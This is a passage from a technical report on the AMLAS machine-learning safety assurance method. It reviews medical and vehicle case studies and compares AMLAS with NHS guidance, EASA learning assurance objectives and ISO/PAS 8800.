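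They followed only part of AMLAS. They worked with expert clinicians to define four hazardous decisions, which corresponds to Stages 1 and 2, and then retrained the model to avoid them, which belongs to Stage 4. They left out data management and deployment testing.

| Hazardous decision | Times a patient was at risk | Share in which clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor when blood pressure is low | 29,089 | 53.7% |
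| Maximum vasopressor when blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid when blood pressure and central venous pressure are low | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid when the patient has normal blood pressure and already has too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Training rewarded the original model when a patient survived 90 days and penalised it when a patient died. The retrained model also received a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, which the team set by trial and error. Clinicians had made one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489 of the 984,269 data points in the records. The original model recommended one at 20,079 data points and the retrained model at 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

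This shows that developers can include safety requirements in training, but the gain is modest. At 1.9% of the points, the "safe" model still makes a recommendation that its designers call hazardous. The study sets no limit on how many are acceptable, so it is unclear whether the model passed. The counts also come from the training data, so they are not the independent verification that Stage 5 requires.

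Because a few thresholds define each hazardous decision, a simple rule outside the model could catch all 18,929 of them, but someone would have to decide what the system should recommend instead. The thresholds may also be wrong for some patients. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians sometimes have good reasons for such decisions, for example when a patient with bleeding around the brain needs unusually high blood pressure. The records may also include dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, and the model would have learned from those decisions too.

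### Prostate biopsies

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for using Paige Prostate, a commercial product that examines images of prostate biopsies for cancer, in NHS hospitals. Paterson and colleagues count this as an application of AMLAS. Because the product already existed, the team mapped the steps of the hospital's work, looked for hazards in them and built an argument for deployment, rather than going back through the data and training.

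The clinical evidence comes from the Articulate Pro study, which covered 1,613 cases at three NHS centres. According to *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, pathologists used AI assistance in 1,049 of them. The researchers introduced it gradually, starting with a phase without AI. After that, pathologists diagnosed unaided and locked their report before they saw the AI output, then reviewed any disagreement before the report became final.

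In this part of the study, the AI output led to a change in the diagnosis or cancer grade of 21 out of 386 patients, and five of these changes could have affected treatment. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents the results as evidence of safe and effective use. They are good evidence that a second look can be useful. A safety case also needs an estimate of how often a wrong AI output leads a pathologist to abandon a correct diagnosis. Even if this happened to none of the 386 patients, the formula from Stage 5 would rule out only rates above about 0.8%.

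### What changes when a clinician acts on the output

In most medical uses, a person decides what to do with the component's output, whereas the detector in an automated car sends its results directly to other software. The hazard in these medical uses therefore depends on what that person sees, and when. For example, a pathologist who looked only at the marked area in the under-marked tissue mentioned under Stage 6 could underestimate the disease. A team therefore needs requirements for the display as well as for the diagnosis.

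When pathologists see the AI's result matters as much. Suppose the system misses cancer in 2% of cases. If pathologists read the slides first and find nine out of ten of those cancers, 0.2% of cases go wrong. If they see the AI's result while they read and trust it too much, they might find only six out of ten, and 0.8% go wrong. A hospital that starts with the AI as a second reader and later shows its output from the start has therefore changed the safety case, even if the software and its test results are the same.

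The same limitation applies to the sepsis results. Festor and colleagues compare the AI Clinician with human clinicians, but in a hospital the two would work together. Clinicians might reject most of the hazardous recommendations, or they might follow them and still make their own mistakes. Only a test in which clinicians use the system can show which of these happens.

### How AMLAS entered NHS guidance

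Two English standards already require safety cases for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy a system, as NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* explains. NHS Digital's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* states that compliance with both is mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. AMLAS fits easily into this framework because it also produces a safety case.

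The University of York's *Safety Assurance FRamework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain (SAFR)* describes the project that first linked healthcare with AMLAS. The project's partners reviewed AMLAS and concluded that healthcare needed a supplement to it rather than a separate method. They also added an introduction to AI and its safety problems to the clinical safety training of NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body in England.

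*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) reports a review that included three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes software that acts as a second reader of mammograms, and the other makes software that predicts which patients are likely to need emergency care. Both manufacturers understood why safety work should start from the whole system, but neither derived its ML requirements that way. They relied on performance figures and assumed that a more accurate model was a safer one.

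The manufacturers' comments show where AMLAS would change their work. The mammogram company tests its model at each new hospital and recalibrates it with local data if necessary. Under AMLAS, a recalibrated model is an update and must go through Stage 6 again. The other company used the same held-back 25% of its data for validation and reporting, so it had no separate verification data. It also warned that engineers want to deploy models and may see safety as extra work. The review is useful but small, and staff of two healthcare companies and one of the inventors of AMLAS helped write it.

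The February 2023 edition of NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* gives manufacturers five themes to consider while applying AMLAS.

| Theme | What the guidance asks for |
|---|---|
| Whole-system safety | A hazard analysis that covers technology, people and the flow of information |
| Healthcare professionals | Their help with the environment description, requirements, data checks, scenarios and integration tests |
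| Metrics and "soft constraints" | A reason for each metric, and explicit thought about qualities such as trust and explainability |
| Data | A safety requirement for drift (a change in the data after release), and checks for bias against groups of patients |
| Live deployment | A clear split of duties between manufacturer and hospital for integration, monitoring and changes |

The last theme fills a gap in AMLAS, which barely covers who should monitor a component in use. A manufacturer can't see every patient, and a hospital may not notice that a model is slowly getting worse. According to the guidance, high overall performance can also hide failures on rare conditions.

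NHS Digital lists six places where clinicians should contribute, but none is in Stage 5. This is a weakness, because a verifier without medical training may not know which errors would harm a patient. The guidance's references to the argument patterns also need care, since one passage places the drift requirement under strategy S6.2 and another under S6.4. The guidance follows version 1, so it advises considering monitoring under G6.3, which covers integration testing in the 2025 pattern, and its advice on modifications refers to G6.8, which the 2025 pattern doesn't contain.

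A clinical safety officer, the clinician responsible for an organisation's clinical risk management, can best use the supplement as a list of questions to ask a supplier. Its recommendations are not binding, unlike the two DCB standards. NHS England's later guidance on AI tools that write notes during consultations also relies on the binding standards. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reports that NHS England tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the key risks and complete the DCB0160 documents.

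### Industry, nuclear work and defence

There is much less evidence for other sectors. York's home page for the method states that industries "across the globe" have used AMLAS and that organisations have built it into their safety processes, but it names few of them. It quotes only one company, Craft Prospect, whose head of autonomous systems mentions a simulated wildfire mission and continuing work on other space technology. The wildfire paper reports that people had downloaded the guidance more than 1,000 times, which shows interest but not use.

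Paterson and colleagues name healthcare, automotive and aerospace as areas where teams have applied AMLAS. Their list, which they don't claim is complete, leaves out the neural controllers of the company Luffy AI and a robotic arm for nuclear decommissioning. For defence, they say that AMLAS has supported guidance and cite a short introductory book from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A mention in guidance shows that officials know the method, but it gives engineers no requirements, data or test results to learn from.

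### The cases side by side

The table includes the main vehicle cases for comparison.

| Case | Domain | Stages completed | Evidence published | AMLAS authors involved? | In service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire detector | Space | 1 to 5, and part of 6 | Requirements, arguments and test results | Yes | No |
| AI Clinician | Intensive care | Parts of 1, 2 and 4 | Hazardous decisions and results on training data | Yes | No |
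| Paige Prostate | Pathology | Hazard analysis and deployment only | Deployment safety case and a clinical study | Yes | Yes |
| SMIRK | Road | All six | Code, data, results and the full safety case | No | No, simulator only |
| Apollo's trajectory predictor | Road | 1, 2 and 6, with large gaps | Argument without test figures | No | Outside analysis of existing software |
| AMLAS-RL delivery vehicle | Road | 1 to 5, with 6 in outline | Simulation results | Yes | No, simulator only |

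Paige Prostate is the only one of these components in use, and its safety team started work after the product was finished. Where AMLAS shaped the development, the component stayed in a simulator or a research setting. So these cases don't show whether safety work alongside development leads to a component that is safe in service, which is the main promise of AMLAS.

Much of the evidence depends on the inventors of AMLAS, who took part in four of the six cases in the table. This is natural for a new method and makes it more likely that the team applied it as intended, but it gives little evidence of how well an ordinary company would manage alone. SMIRK is the best evidence on that, and its team found it had to work out many of the details for itself.

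### What the AMLAS authors learned

Paterson and colleagues' main lesson from the AI Clinician is that the scope and safety requirements were the hardest part to define, because sepsis is uncertain and doctors disagree about the right treatment. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments were unsafe and how the model could contribute to them. The NHS review supports this lesson, since both manufacturers had good performance figures but neither had explicitly linked those figures to a hazard.

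They see AMLAS's insistence on this chain as a strength. In their view, the weakness is in ML practice, where people ask whether the technology is safe instead of whether the system around it is. In healthcare, it is often unclear where one system or service ends and the next begins, so they want teams to combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system, such as SACE. This is a fair point, but AMLAS is also partly at fault. The wildfire team followed the chain from hazard to requirement and still applied a national limit on false alarms to a single state. AMLAS required a rationale for that number but had no step that would have exposed the mistake.

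Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements and how to justify the desired properties of data on safety grounds. Both questions matter in the wildfire case, where the result of no false detections depended on a threshold of 0.99 that nobody had derived from a hazard, and the data check accepted a small error in the labels as normal for large data sets.

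## Using AMLAS alongside EASA learning assurance

A company that wants to install a learned component in a European aircraft has to satisfy the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's approach to such components is *learning assurance*, a set of planned actions that give enough confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component performs as required, generalises and is robust. A team that has followed AMLAS already has much of the evidence, organised as an argument. The team still has to rearrange that evidence to fit EASA's numbered objectives, many of which have no counterpart in AMLAS.

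### Which texts are binding

The main text is EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 2 of which came out in 2024. EASA says it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", but it can still affect a project because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a specific certification question with one applicant.

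EASA began formal rulemaking with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU AI Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. The public had three months to comment. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026, EASA's page still presented the first notice as a proposal.

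The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are also preparing a joint standard on machine learning, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324.

| Text | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in 2024 | No, though EASA can apply parts of it to a project |
| Notice 2025-07 | Proposal | No |
| Second notice | Planned for 2026 | No |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | In preparation when Issue 2 came out | No, but EASA plans to refer to industry standards in its own guidance |
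| EU AI Act | Law | Yes, but for aircraft mainly through aviation rules |

A team should check for newer versions before finalizing its plan, and name the edition whenever it cites an objective. EASA slides from November 2025 show some ethics objectives moving to human factors or explainability, so objective numbers from Issue 2 may not match the final rules. All the objective numbers below come from Issue 2.

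### Two classifications that decide the workload

EASA first classifies an application by how much authority the system has. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who decides and acts. At Level 2, the system can choose and perform actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Level 3 systems have full authority, and Issue 2 does not cover them. The aid described under Stage 2, which warns taxiing pilots about No Entry signs, would probably be Level 1. A stop-sign detector in a car that brakes without supervision would be closer to Level 3.

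The second classification is the development assurance level, which runs from A for the most critical functions to D for functions whose failure has minor effects. EASA initially accepts supervised learning in aircraft only at levels C and D, and unsupervised learning only at D. It does not accept components that keep learning in service, and it leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue of its guidance.

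The assurance level and the AI level together determine which of the 130 objectives in Issue 2 apply. Depending on the assurance level, the applicant must satisfy an objective with independence, must satisfy it without independence, or may choose whether to satisfy it. Other objectives apply only from a certain AI level, and the 34 labelled "human factors" are for AI Level 2. AMLAS has no such scale, so an AMLAS team needs both classifications before it can estimate the extra work.

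### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests going up the right. EASA draws machine learning development as a W, made of two Vs. The first V goes down from requirements to training and up to tests of the trained model. The second goes down to implementation on the aircraft's hardware and up to tests of that implementation.

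1. **Requirements (DA-02 to DA-09).** The applicant lists the safety, security, functional, operational and interface requirements. It defines the operational design domain (ODD), specifies the quality of the data, and validates all of these. Any new requirement that emerges later goes back to the system safety assessment.
2. **Data management (DM-01 to DM-07).** The applicant collects, labels and prepares the data, divides it into training, validation and test sets, and checks it.
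3. **Learning process management (LM-01 to LM-04).** Before training, the applicant chooses the type of model, the learning algorithm, the loss function and the acceptable performance. It also qualifies the training tools and estimates how well the model will generalise.
4. **Training (LM-05 to LM-07).** The applicant trains the model, records the training curves, and shows that it can reproduce the process.
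5. **Learning process verification (LM-08 to LM-15).** The applicant evaluates the trained model on the test set. It checks that small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, don't upset the output, and that the model copes with adverse conditions.
6. **Implementation (IMP-01 to IMP-05).** Engineers convert the trained model into the *inference model*, the version that will run on the aircraft.
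7. **Verification of the inference model (IMP-06 to IMP-11).** The applicant repeats the main tests on this version and integrates it with the surrounding equipment.
8. **Independent checks of data and learning (DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12).** The applicant confirms that the earlier checks were correct and complete. EASA calls this "verification of verification".
9. **Requirements verification (DA-10).** The applicant verifies the requirements on the fully integrated system, using conventional methods.

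Like AMLAS, the process is iterative. If the trained model fails in step 5, the developers may return to the data or the training settings. EASA warns that they may then need a new test set.

In Step 8, EASA expects the applicant to evaluate performance for all pairs of ODD parameters, a coverage target that AMLAS lacks. The six features in the stop-sign requirement MLR2 have 183 pairs of values, compared with 1,728 full combinations. Testing each pair 59 times, to exclude a 5% failure rate as in Stage 5, would take at least 944 images, compared with 101,952 for testing every full combination 59 times. Pairwise testing is therefore feasible but, like the pairwise data check in Stage 3, it can miss failures that happen only when three conditions occur together.

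### Where the AMLAS artefacts fit

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama et al., 2023) reviews both AMLAS and EASA's earlier Level 1 guidance. The table below comes from comparing version 1 of AMLAS with Issue 2 of the concept paper, not from a published mapping, so neither York nor EASA has approved it.

| AMLAS stage and artefacts | EASA step and objectives | What EASA adds |
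|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping: [A] to [E] | Description of use: CO-01 to CO-06; classification: CL-01; safety assessment: SA-01; requirements: DA-02 | The AI level and the assurance level |
| 2. Safety requirements: [H], [J] | Requirements: DA-02, DA-03, DA-07 to DA-09; acceptable performance: LM-02 | Requirements that don't concern safety |
| 3. Data: [L] to [Q], [S] | Data requirements: DA-04, DA-05; data management: DM-01 to DM-07 | Traceability and protection from corruption |
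| 4. Learning: [U], [V], [X] | Management and training: LM-01 to LM-07; parts of learning verification: LM-08, LM-11, LM-15 | Qualified tools, reproducible training, generalisation bounds |
| 5. Verification: [Z], [AA] | Learning verification: LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-14; completeness: DM-08, LM-16 | Verified generalisation bounds and coverage of all pairs |
| 6. Deployment: [DD], [FF] | Implementation and inference model: IMP-01 to IMP-12; requirements verification: DA-10; monitoring and recording: EXP-04 to EXP-09, SA-02, SA-03 | Separate evidence for the inference model; recorded data for investigators |
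| Completed arguments: [G], [K], [T], [Y], [CC], [HH] | None; SRM-01 is the closest | |
| None, or only where safety is affected | Security: IS-01 to IS-03; ethics: ET-01 to ET-08; explainability: EXP-01 to EXP-03, EXP-10 to EXP-19; human factors: HF-01 to HF-34 | The whole subject |

The match is approximate, even where the names are similar. EASA's "AI/ML constituent" is close to an ML component in AMLAS, but it explicitly includes the software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. For the stop-sign detector, the constituent would include the software that evens out the light in each frame.

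The names of the data sets are more likely to cause mistakes. EASA's training and validation sets both belong to the AMLAS development data [N]. Its test set, like the AMLAS verification data [P], is used to test the finished model. But EASA expects each set to be complete and representative, so an AMLAS team needs the random sample described under Stage 5 as well as the hard cases in [P].

The two methods also differ on what to do with inputs that mislead the model. EASA suggests that developers could add them to the training data, whereas AMLAS keeps them secret from developers. A team that follows EASA's suggestion should replace those inputs in its test set.

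### Evidence for two models

Version 1 of AMLAS includes converting the model for its final hardware in Activity 15, while EASA has a separate set of objectives for it. The applicant first sets the permitted difference between the outputs of the original and converted models (IMP-01). It then shows that the conversion preserved the model's properties (IMP-06) and assesses the differences between the training and aircraft platforms (IMP-07). Next, it repeats the tests of performance, stability and robustness (IMP-08 to IMP-10). Finally, it tests the constituent on the target hardware and then with its real interfaces and sensors (IMP-11). This last test could reveal a mismatch like the one between the wildfire detector's training images and its satellite camera.

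EASA assigns changes that affect the model's behaviour, such as pruning or quantisation, to the learning phase (LM-06), so that learning verification covers them. During implementation, it allows only changes that keep behaviour and performance within the agreed tolerances. Its examples of allowed changes include the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format, so a conversion from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers could belong to either phase. The team has to measure the conversion's effect to find out which.

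The team in the published stop-sign example converts its detector after Stage 5. For EASA's purposes, it would be safer to convert a trial version earlier and run the Stage 5 tests on both the original and the converted version. If the team verifies all the model's properties on the target hardware, IMP-07 no longer applies, which saves some work. The choice of hardware can also add work, because EASA's existing guidance does not cover the peculiarities of graphics processors, which many neural networks run on.

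### Putting a number on generalisation

Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". If E_in is the error measured during development and E_out is the error in service, the generalisation gap is

G = |E_out − E_in|.

A bound states that G is below some value ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ. One way to get a bound is from the VC dimension *d*, a measure of how complex a pattern a family of models can fit. In the formula that EASA prints, with *N* training examples,

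G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

Suppose *d* is 10,000, which is low for a modern neural network, and δ is 0.05. With the 52,000 German sign images, the bound is 0.67, which means the error rate in service is guaranteed to be at most 67 percentage points higher than in development. That guarantee is useless. Reducing the bound to five percentage points would require about 35 million images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

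It therefore also allows bounds calculated from test results, which don't depend on the model's complexity. The worked safety argument already contains one such bound, the upper limit of 0.39% on the miss rate. AMLAS doesn't require this calculation, but a team that has done it is well prepared for LM-04, though it still has to work out what the margin means for the safety assessment. LM-14 calls for the applicant to verify the bound on test data, so a team that derives its bound from one sample should check it on another.

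### Explainability, security and ethics

AMLAS includes explainability only where it affects safety. EASA requires the applicant to list the non-users who need explanations, such as engineers and accident investigators (EXP-01), state what they need (EXP-02) and choose suitable methods (EXP-03). One such method is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Ten further objectives deal with explanations for pilots and other users, including how detailed they should be and when they should appear.

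The system must also indicate how confident it is in its output (EXP-04), based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. A detector's raw score may not be enough, because a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that the detector is right 90% of the time. The monitors planned in Stage 6 of AMLAS cover much of EXP-05 to EXP-07, which concern inputs, outputs and confidence. Recording (EXP-09) takes more work because investigators must be able to reconstruct what the system received and produced before an accident. For airborne systems, EASA anticipates a memory that survives a crash.

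The applicant identifies the security threats that could affect safety, documents its countermeasures, and tests whether they work (IS-01 to IS-03). One threat is "poisoning", in which an attacker alters the training data. Version 1 of AMLAS has no security assessment, so that work is a separate task for a specialist.

The ethics objectives are broader and include data protection (ET-03), the system's effect on the environment (ET-06) and the risk that users lose their skills (ET-08). An AMLAS safety case would contribute little to an assessment of carbon emissions. But loss of skill affects safety, so the team could use its ET-08 assessment to support any claim that pilots will notice signs the detector misses.

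### Where EASA fills gaps in AMLAS

Some of this extra work fills gaps in AMLAS. AMLAS requires the acceptable level of risk to be set elsewhere, and EASA provides one criterion, that a system with machine learning should pose no more risk than an equivalent conventional system. AMLAS also doesn't specify what to measure in service. Under SA-03, the applicant must set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, and the organisation must then run a continuous safety assessment on the recorded data. A team could use the results of this assessment to support G6.3, the claim about continued safety in operation.

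EASA is also more specific about reused models. If a team starts from another model's weights, as the stop-sign team did, almost all the data and learning objectives still apply. The team also has to analyse whether the original model suits the new task and deactivate any unneeded functions (RU-02 and RU-03).

EASA lists the objectives to revisit when an approved model changes. If only the computer changes, the team can usually keep its evidence on data and training, but it must repeat the implementation and inference-model objectives. If a system approved for one airport moves to another, the data objectives and most of the learning objectives apply again. EASA's list is a better starting point for planning an update than AMLAS, which simply requires a team to repeat Stage 6 after every update.

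### What AMLAS adds

EASA's objectives mostly specify what an applicant must define, do or document. For many measures, including those in LM-02, the applicant also sets the acceptable level. A team could set a weak limit, meet it and mark the objective as complete.

EASA does have safeguards against this. The applicant must validate its requirements (DA-07), and where the safety assessment needs numbers, the performance metrics must give a cautious estimate of how often the component will fail. But the reasoning may be scattered over several documents. AMLAS brings it together in one argument, which Hawkins and colleagues say is meant to explain how far the evidence supports each claim. In the worked branch, for example, J2.1 gives the reason for the limit of one missed sign in 200 right next to the limit, which makes it easier to notice if the limit is weak.

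An AMLAS argument is most useful for objective SRM-01, where the applicant has to decide whether it has covered the learning assurance and explainability objectives well enough or whether the system needs another layer of protection. The remaining risk depends on how serious the gaps are, which a list of satisfied objectives doesn't show. The applicant can use the argument to see which claims the gaps weaken. If G5.6 is still open, for example, nobody has shown that the test computer behaves like the one in the aircraft.

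The AMLAS argument is extra work that no EASA objective explicitly requires. A team can limit the work by citing EASA objective numbers in the argument. For instance, the reference to the test results [Z] could cite LM-09 and LM-10. Objectives that don't fit in the argument, such as ET-06, would go in a separate list.

### Answering one objective: DA-04

DA-04 requires the applicant to specify the quality of all data used for training, testing and verification. The corresponding AMLAS artefact is the data requirements [L]. The next table compares EASA's eight minimum topics with DR1 to DR5, the published data requirements for the stop-sign detector.

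| Topic in DA-04 | What the AMLAS artefacts contain | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the intended use | DR1 and DR2 | A measurable replacement for "sufficiently" in DR1 |
| Origin of the data | The sources recorded in the log [Q] | A requirement that every image has a known source |
| Labelling process | DR3, but only for the finished boxes | Who labels, with what instructions, and how they settle disagreements |
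| Format, accuracy and resolution | DR3 for the accuracy of the boxes | A file format and a minimum resolution |
| Traceability through every processing step | The steps recorded in [Q] | A link from each final image to its original |
| Protection from corruption | Nothing | A check that files have not changed |
| Completeness and representativeness | DR5 for completeness | A target distribution |
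| Independence of the data sets | The separation of [N], [O] and [P] | A written rule for dividing the images |

Much of the missing material is quick to write. For example, a requirement to address data corruption could read: "The team records a checksum for each image when collecting it, and the training software rejects any image whose checksum has changed."

Representativeness is harder because EASA expects the data to follow the right distribution, while DR4 requires equal numbers of every sign. The team could limit DR4 to the training data, explain why equal numbers help the model learn rare signs, and draw the test set from randomly chosen routes.

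Issue 2 gives two different answers on whether test data should be independent of training data. A note to DA-04 suggests that a low-criticality application might tolerate some overlap between the two, but the guidance on DM-07 states that in safety-related applications the test set should share no data point with the training and validation sets. The stricter version is the safer choice, together with the split by physical sign recommended under Stage 3.

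The justification report [M] then explains why these requirements are sufficient for this detector. DA-04 doesn't require this explanation, but the team can use it as part of its response to DA-07.

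## Using AMLAS alongside ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry has its own specification for AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*), published in December 2024, almost four years after AMLAS. It covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and deals mainly with machine learning. ISO acknowledges that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the product or the process, so the specification concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. AMLAS has the same aim, so a team can reuse most of its AMLAS evidence. The main gaps in that evidence are in safety management, safety analysis, operation and tools.

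PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can publish faster and with less consensus than a full International Standard. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800. Using it is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it, but a team that claims to conform must meet every applicable requirement marked "shall".

### Faults and insufficient performance

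ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two existing standards to AI. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a damaged memory chip. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard that SMIRK's developers combined with AMLAS, deals with functional insufficiencies, where every part works as designed but the design or its specification isn't good enough. In *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar by a software vendor and a safety consultancy, Mickle and Nelson quote the definition of AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors caused by faults or functional insufficiencies. They trace an AI model's functional insufficiencies to its data, design or requirements, each of which has its own clause in ISO/PAS 8800.

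| Problem in the stop-sign detector | Cause | Where to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| A memory error changes one of the model's weights | Hardware fault | ISO 26262 |
| A script shifts every class number by one | Tool error | ISO 26262 and clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The detector misses half-hidden signs because few training images show them | Data | ISO 21448 and clause 11 |
| The network is too small to recognise a sign nine pixels wide | Design | ISO 21448 and clause 10 |
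| Nobody required the detector to work in snow | Requirements | ISO 21448 and clause 9 |

ISO 21448 covers only functions that depend on awareness of the vehicle's surroundings. It doesn't apply to an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its own performance, but ISO/PAS 8800 does.

Like AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to safety work on the whole vehicle, so a team also needs the two older standards. Hawkins and colleagues had already listed an early edition of ISO 21448 among the documents to use with AMLAS.

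The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 explains how it relates to five other ISO or IEC publications, which do not include AMLAS. Bibliographies in ISO documents are for information only, so even an entry there would not make AMLAS a recognised way to conform. A team has to show clause by clause that its AMLAS evidence is sufficient.

### The planned successor

ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publishing it. A list of new projects (ISO, 2026) includes a two-part replacement proposed the same day, again as a publicly available specification. ISO abandoned that plan in favour of a full International Standard and registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026.

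According to ISO's catalogue entries for *Road Vehicles*, Part 1 covers definitions and concepts, Part 2 will set general requirements for any kind of AI, and later parts will add detail on particular methods such as machine learning. Neither entry gives a publication date. ISO allows 36 months for most of the new standards in its February list, which would put publication in late 2029.

Until then, a team has to work with the 2024 edition and should cite the year along with the clause number, because the requirements on data and training may move to one of the later parts.

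### From AMLAS stages to ISO clauses

The table compares version 1 of AMLAS with clauses 7 to 15 of the 2024 edition. It isn't an official mapping.

| ISO/PAS 8800 clause | AMLAS stages and artefacts | Match | What AMLAS lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Safety management | The order of the six stages and the feedback between them | Weak | A safety plan, named responsibilities and a link to the company's ISO 26262 management |
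| 8. Assurance argument | All stages: [G], [K], [T], [Y], [CC], [HH] | Close | An activity for evaluating the finished argument |
| 9. Safety requirements | Stages 1 and 2: [A] to [E], [H], [J] | Close | A report to the vehicle's developers on where the AI system falls short |
| 10. Technology and design measures | Stage 4: [U], [V]; Stage 6: [DD] | Partial | A systematic choice of design measures, such as redundancy |
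| 11. Data | Stage 3: [L] to [Q], [S] | Close | A safety analysis of the data sets, and their maintenance |
| 12. Verification and validation | Stage 4: [X]; Stage 5: [Z], [AA]; Stage 6: [EE], [FF] | Close for the model, partial for the integrated system | Tests at each level of integration |
| 13. Safety analysis | Stage 6: [DD]; feedback to the hazard analysis | Partial | A method for tracing AI errors to their causes |
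| 14. Operation | Stage 6: [DD]; claim G6.3 | Partial | Field data, evaluation of risk in the field, and approval after retraining |
| 15. Development tools | Stage 4: a justification in [U] | Weak | Evidence that the tools and software frameworks are trustworthy |

AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 use the word "validation" differently. In AMLAS, artefact [J] records the validation of the requirements, usually before a model exists. In clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800, safety validation confirms that the AI system meets its allocated requirements once it is part of the vehicle, so [J] cannot replace the validation report. Clause 10 also requires developers to evaluate the model on a "validation dataset". An AMLAS team could take this to mean either part of [N] or the internal test data [O], so the team should state which set it used.

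### The stop-sign detector in the BSI use case

The best evidence on how AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 fit together is a use case that Hawkins wrote in January 2025 for BSI, the British standards body. He is AMLAS's first author and a member of the BSI committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee behind ISO/PAS 8800, so he knows both well but is not an independent judge of whether they fit.

The use case follows the first five AMLAS stages closely, though it never mentions AMLAS. It uses the same detector, most of the same requirements, and AMLAS terms such as "internal test data" and "model development log". It takes the detector through four phases of the specification once, without the repetition that Hawkins expects in a real project. Each phase has its own work products, the documents or results that the specification requires.

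| Clause | Work product | Nearest AMLAS artefact | In the use case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Definition of the input space | [B], parts of [C] and [D] | An ODD description, plus image properties such as size and resolution |
| 9 | AI safety requirements | [E], [H] | SR1 to SR3 |
| 9 | Known insufficiencies and the inputs they affect | Part of [DD] | **Missing** |
| 10 | Architecture | [C], [D] | Image preparation, drawing boxes, classifying signs |
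| 10 | Development process | [U] | YOLO, reused weights and a log |
| 10 | Implemented AI component | [V] | One model chosen from many candidates |
| 11 | Dataset requirements | [L] | DR1 to DR5 |
| 11 | Dataset lifecycle | Activities 6 to 8 | Collection, preprocessing and augmentation |
| 11 | Evidence from each phase of that lifecycle | [N] to [Q], [S] | Three data sets and the checks on them |
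| 11 | Evidence from safety analyses of the data | None; [M] is closest | **Missing** |
| 12 | Verification report | [Z], [AA] | Tests at the extremes, and an analysis of fog |
| 12 | Integrated AI system | None; Activity 15 produces it | **Missing** |
| 12 | Validation report | [FF] | **Missing** |

The use case has content for nine of the 13 work products, though only a sentence or two for some. It leaves out clauses 7, 14 and 15 and has no separate safety analysis under clause 13. Hawkins acknowledges that it doesn't address every requirement. He also assumes that other work deals with random hardware failures and with systematic faults in the computer that runs the model.

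The definition of the input space improves on AMLAS by dividing the space into two parts. The *semantic* input space describes the roads, weather and objects the car may encounter. The *syntactic* input space describes the data that reaches the model, such as the size and resolution of each image. An AMLAS team could add the same division to [B] and [D]. The team would then have an obvious place to record that the model requires pixel values from 0 to 1, which would make a mismatch with the car's software easier to catch.

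The use case is less clear about requirements. Clause 9 requires the team to refine the allocated requirements, justify each refined requirement and trace it to its source. Hawkins presents SR1 to SR3 as the AI safety requirements but derives MLR1 and MLR2 later, under design. A reviewer who followed the clause numbers might conclude that the team had not refined the requirements, so it is better to put both [E] and [H] under clause 9 and refer to [H] from clause 10.

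Hawkins also cites ISO 26262 for the analysis of how many missed signs are acceptable. ISO 21448 is the more natural standard for that analysis, because most misses will come from a detector that is working as designed.

### A known insufficiency that the use case does not record

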